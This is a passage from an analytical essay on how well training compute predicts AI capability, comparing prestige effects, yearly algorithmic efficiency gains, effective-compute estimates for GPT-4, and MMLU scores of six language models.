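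The third possibility is that prestige projects attract money and attention. Rahman and colleagues note that well-funded research has more potential to achieve breakthroughs and get noticed. The costs that Sevilla and colleagues cite fit this view. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaStar had no obvious customers, but each cost more to train than GPT-3, which OpenAI soon sold access to. AlphaGo was the subject of a documentary film.

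Prestige can't explain everything, though. Megatron-Turing NLG, Behemoth and Grok 4 disappointed people despite having rich and famous developers, while R1 drew worldwide attention on a small budget. Publicity also can't account for AlphaFold 2's contest scores or AlphaGo's wins.

GPT-3 is the strongest evidence that compute caused the gains in capability, and AlphaGo is the strongest evidence that success attracts money. Prestige probably explains part of the attention that game-playing systems received, but little of their measured improvement. Separating these explanations properly would take more experiments like GPT-3's, in which a developer trains the same system at several sizes and publishes all the results, but few developers do this for their best-known models.

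### Why raw compute loses meaning over time

A given amount of training compute produces a better model each year, because developers find more efficient methods. Estimates of how fast this happens vary widely:

| Evidence | Implied efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|
| Reaching AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less compute by 2019 | 1.7× |
| R1 outscored GPT-4 after 22 months with a sixth of its compute | at least 2.6× |
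| Scale accounts for two-thirds of progress in language models | about 3.1× |
| The blogger tmychow's assumption for GPT-4.5 | 4× |
| AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero a year later with an eighth of its compute | 8× |

The third row is based on Epoch AI's estimate. If scale accounts for two-thirds of progress and better methods for the rest, better methods contributed half as much as scale on a logarithmic axis. Training compute for notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year, so better methods would have had the same effect as increasing compute about 3.1-fold a year, the square root of 9.5. This result is rough because the estimates of scale's share and compute growth cover different periods.

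The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The slowest is for one image task over seven years. The fastest is for a single year in which developers improved a brand-new method, which probably had more waste to remove. R1's figure also reflects reasoning training, which helps much more with mathematics than with recalling facts. Copying a result usually takes less compute than achieving it first, so several of these figures may overstate how fast efficiency improves at the frontier.

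GPT-4 shows how much the choice matters. It used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3 and came out 2.79 years later. To convert this to effective compute, multiply the raw ratio by the efficiency gain over the same period:

effective ratio = 70 × (annual gain)^2.79

If algorithmic efficiency improved by a factor of 1.7 a year, GPT-4 had about 310 times GPT-3's effective compute. At a factor of 3.1 a year it had about 1,600 times as much, and at a factor of 8 about 23,000 times. These estimates span nearly two orders of magnitude, far more than the uncertainty about GPT-4's raw compute.

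An average gain in training efficiency can also be badly wrong for a single model. Megatron-Turing NLG used 2.7 times as much compute as GPT-3 and came out 1.37 years later. At the average gain of 3.1 times a year, training would have become 4.7 times more efficient in that time, giving the model about 13 times GPT-3's effective compute. But its developers hadn't made training that much more efficient, and it barely outperformed GPT-3.

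Working out each model's efficiency from its test results would correct the figure for Megatron-Turing NLG, but it would also guarantee that effective compute matched capability.

### Long trends and single jumps

Epoch AI calls compute the best available predictor of broad AI capabilities. The strongest evidence for that claim is the record over several years. This table orders six language models by training compute and gives their scores on MMLU's exam questions.

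| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1e23 | 43.9 |
| Gopher | December 2021 | 5.8e23 | 60.0 |
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 5.8e23 | 67.6 |
| Flan-PaLM | October 2022 | 2.5e24 | 75.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 2.6e24 | 70.0 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1e25 | 86.4 |

Compute rises about 70-fold from the top of the table to the bottom, and the score almost doubles. Models with nearly equal compute have scores only 5 to 8 points apart, while the whole table spans more than 42 points. Ranking these models by compute alone gives roughly the same order as ranking them by score.

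The individual steps are much harder to predict. Gopher scored 16 points higher than GPT-3 with less than twice the compute, while GPT-4 scored 11 points higher than Flan-PaLM with eight times as much. This is partly because gains get harder near the top of the scale, but Chinchilla scored almost 8 points higher than Gopher with no extra compute.

The long-run correlation between compute and capability also exaggerates the effect of compute. Methods and data improved and spending grew over the same years, and any two things that rise steadily will be correlated. Comparisons within one model family, such as the different sizes of GPT-3 or Llama 3, are more convincing because the methods barely change. They give good evidence that more compute improves models when other factors stay the same.

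Training methods rarely stay the same from one landmark model to the next, which makes it hard to predict a jump from compute alone. R1's reasoning training helped it match a version of Grok 3 that had used 130 times as much compute but didn't reason before answering. Compute for the largest training runs grows by a factor of 4 to 5 each year, so a 130-fold increase takes more than three years.

Growth at that rate multiplies compute by at least a million over a decade, enough to outweigh even large differences in method. Over six months, compute only doubles, and a new training method can easily matter more.
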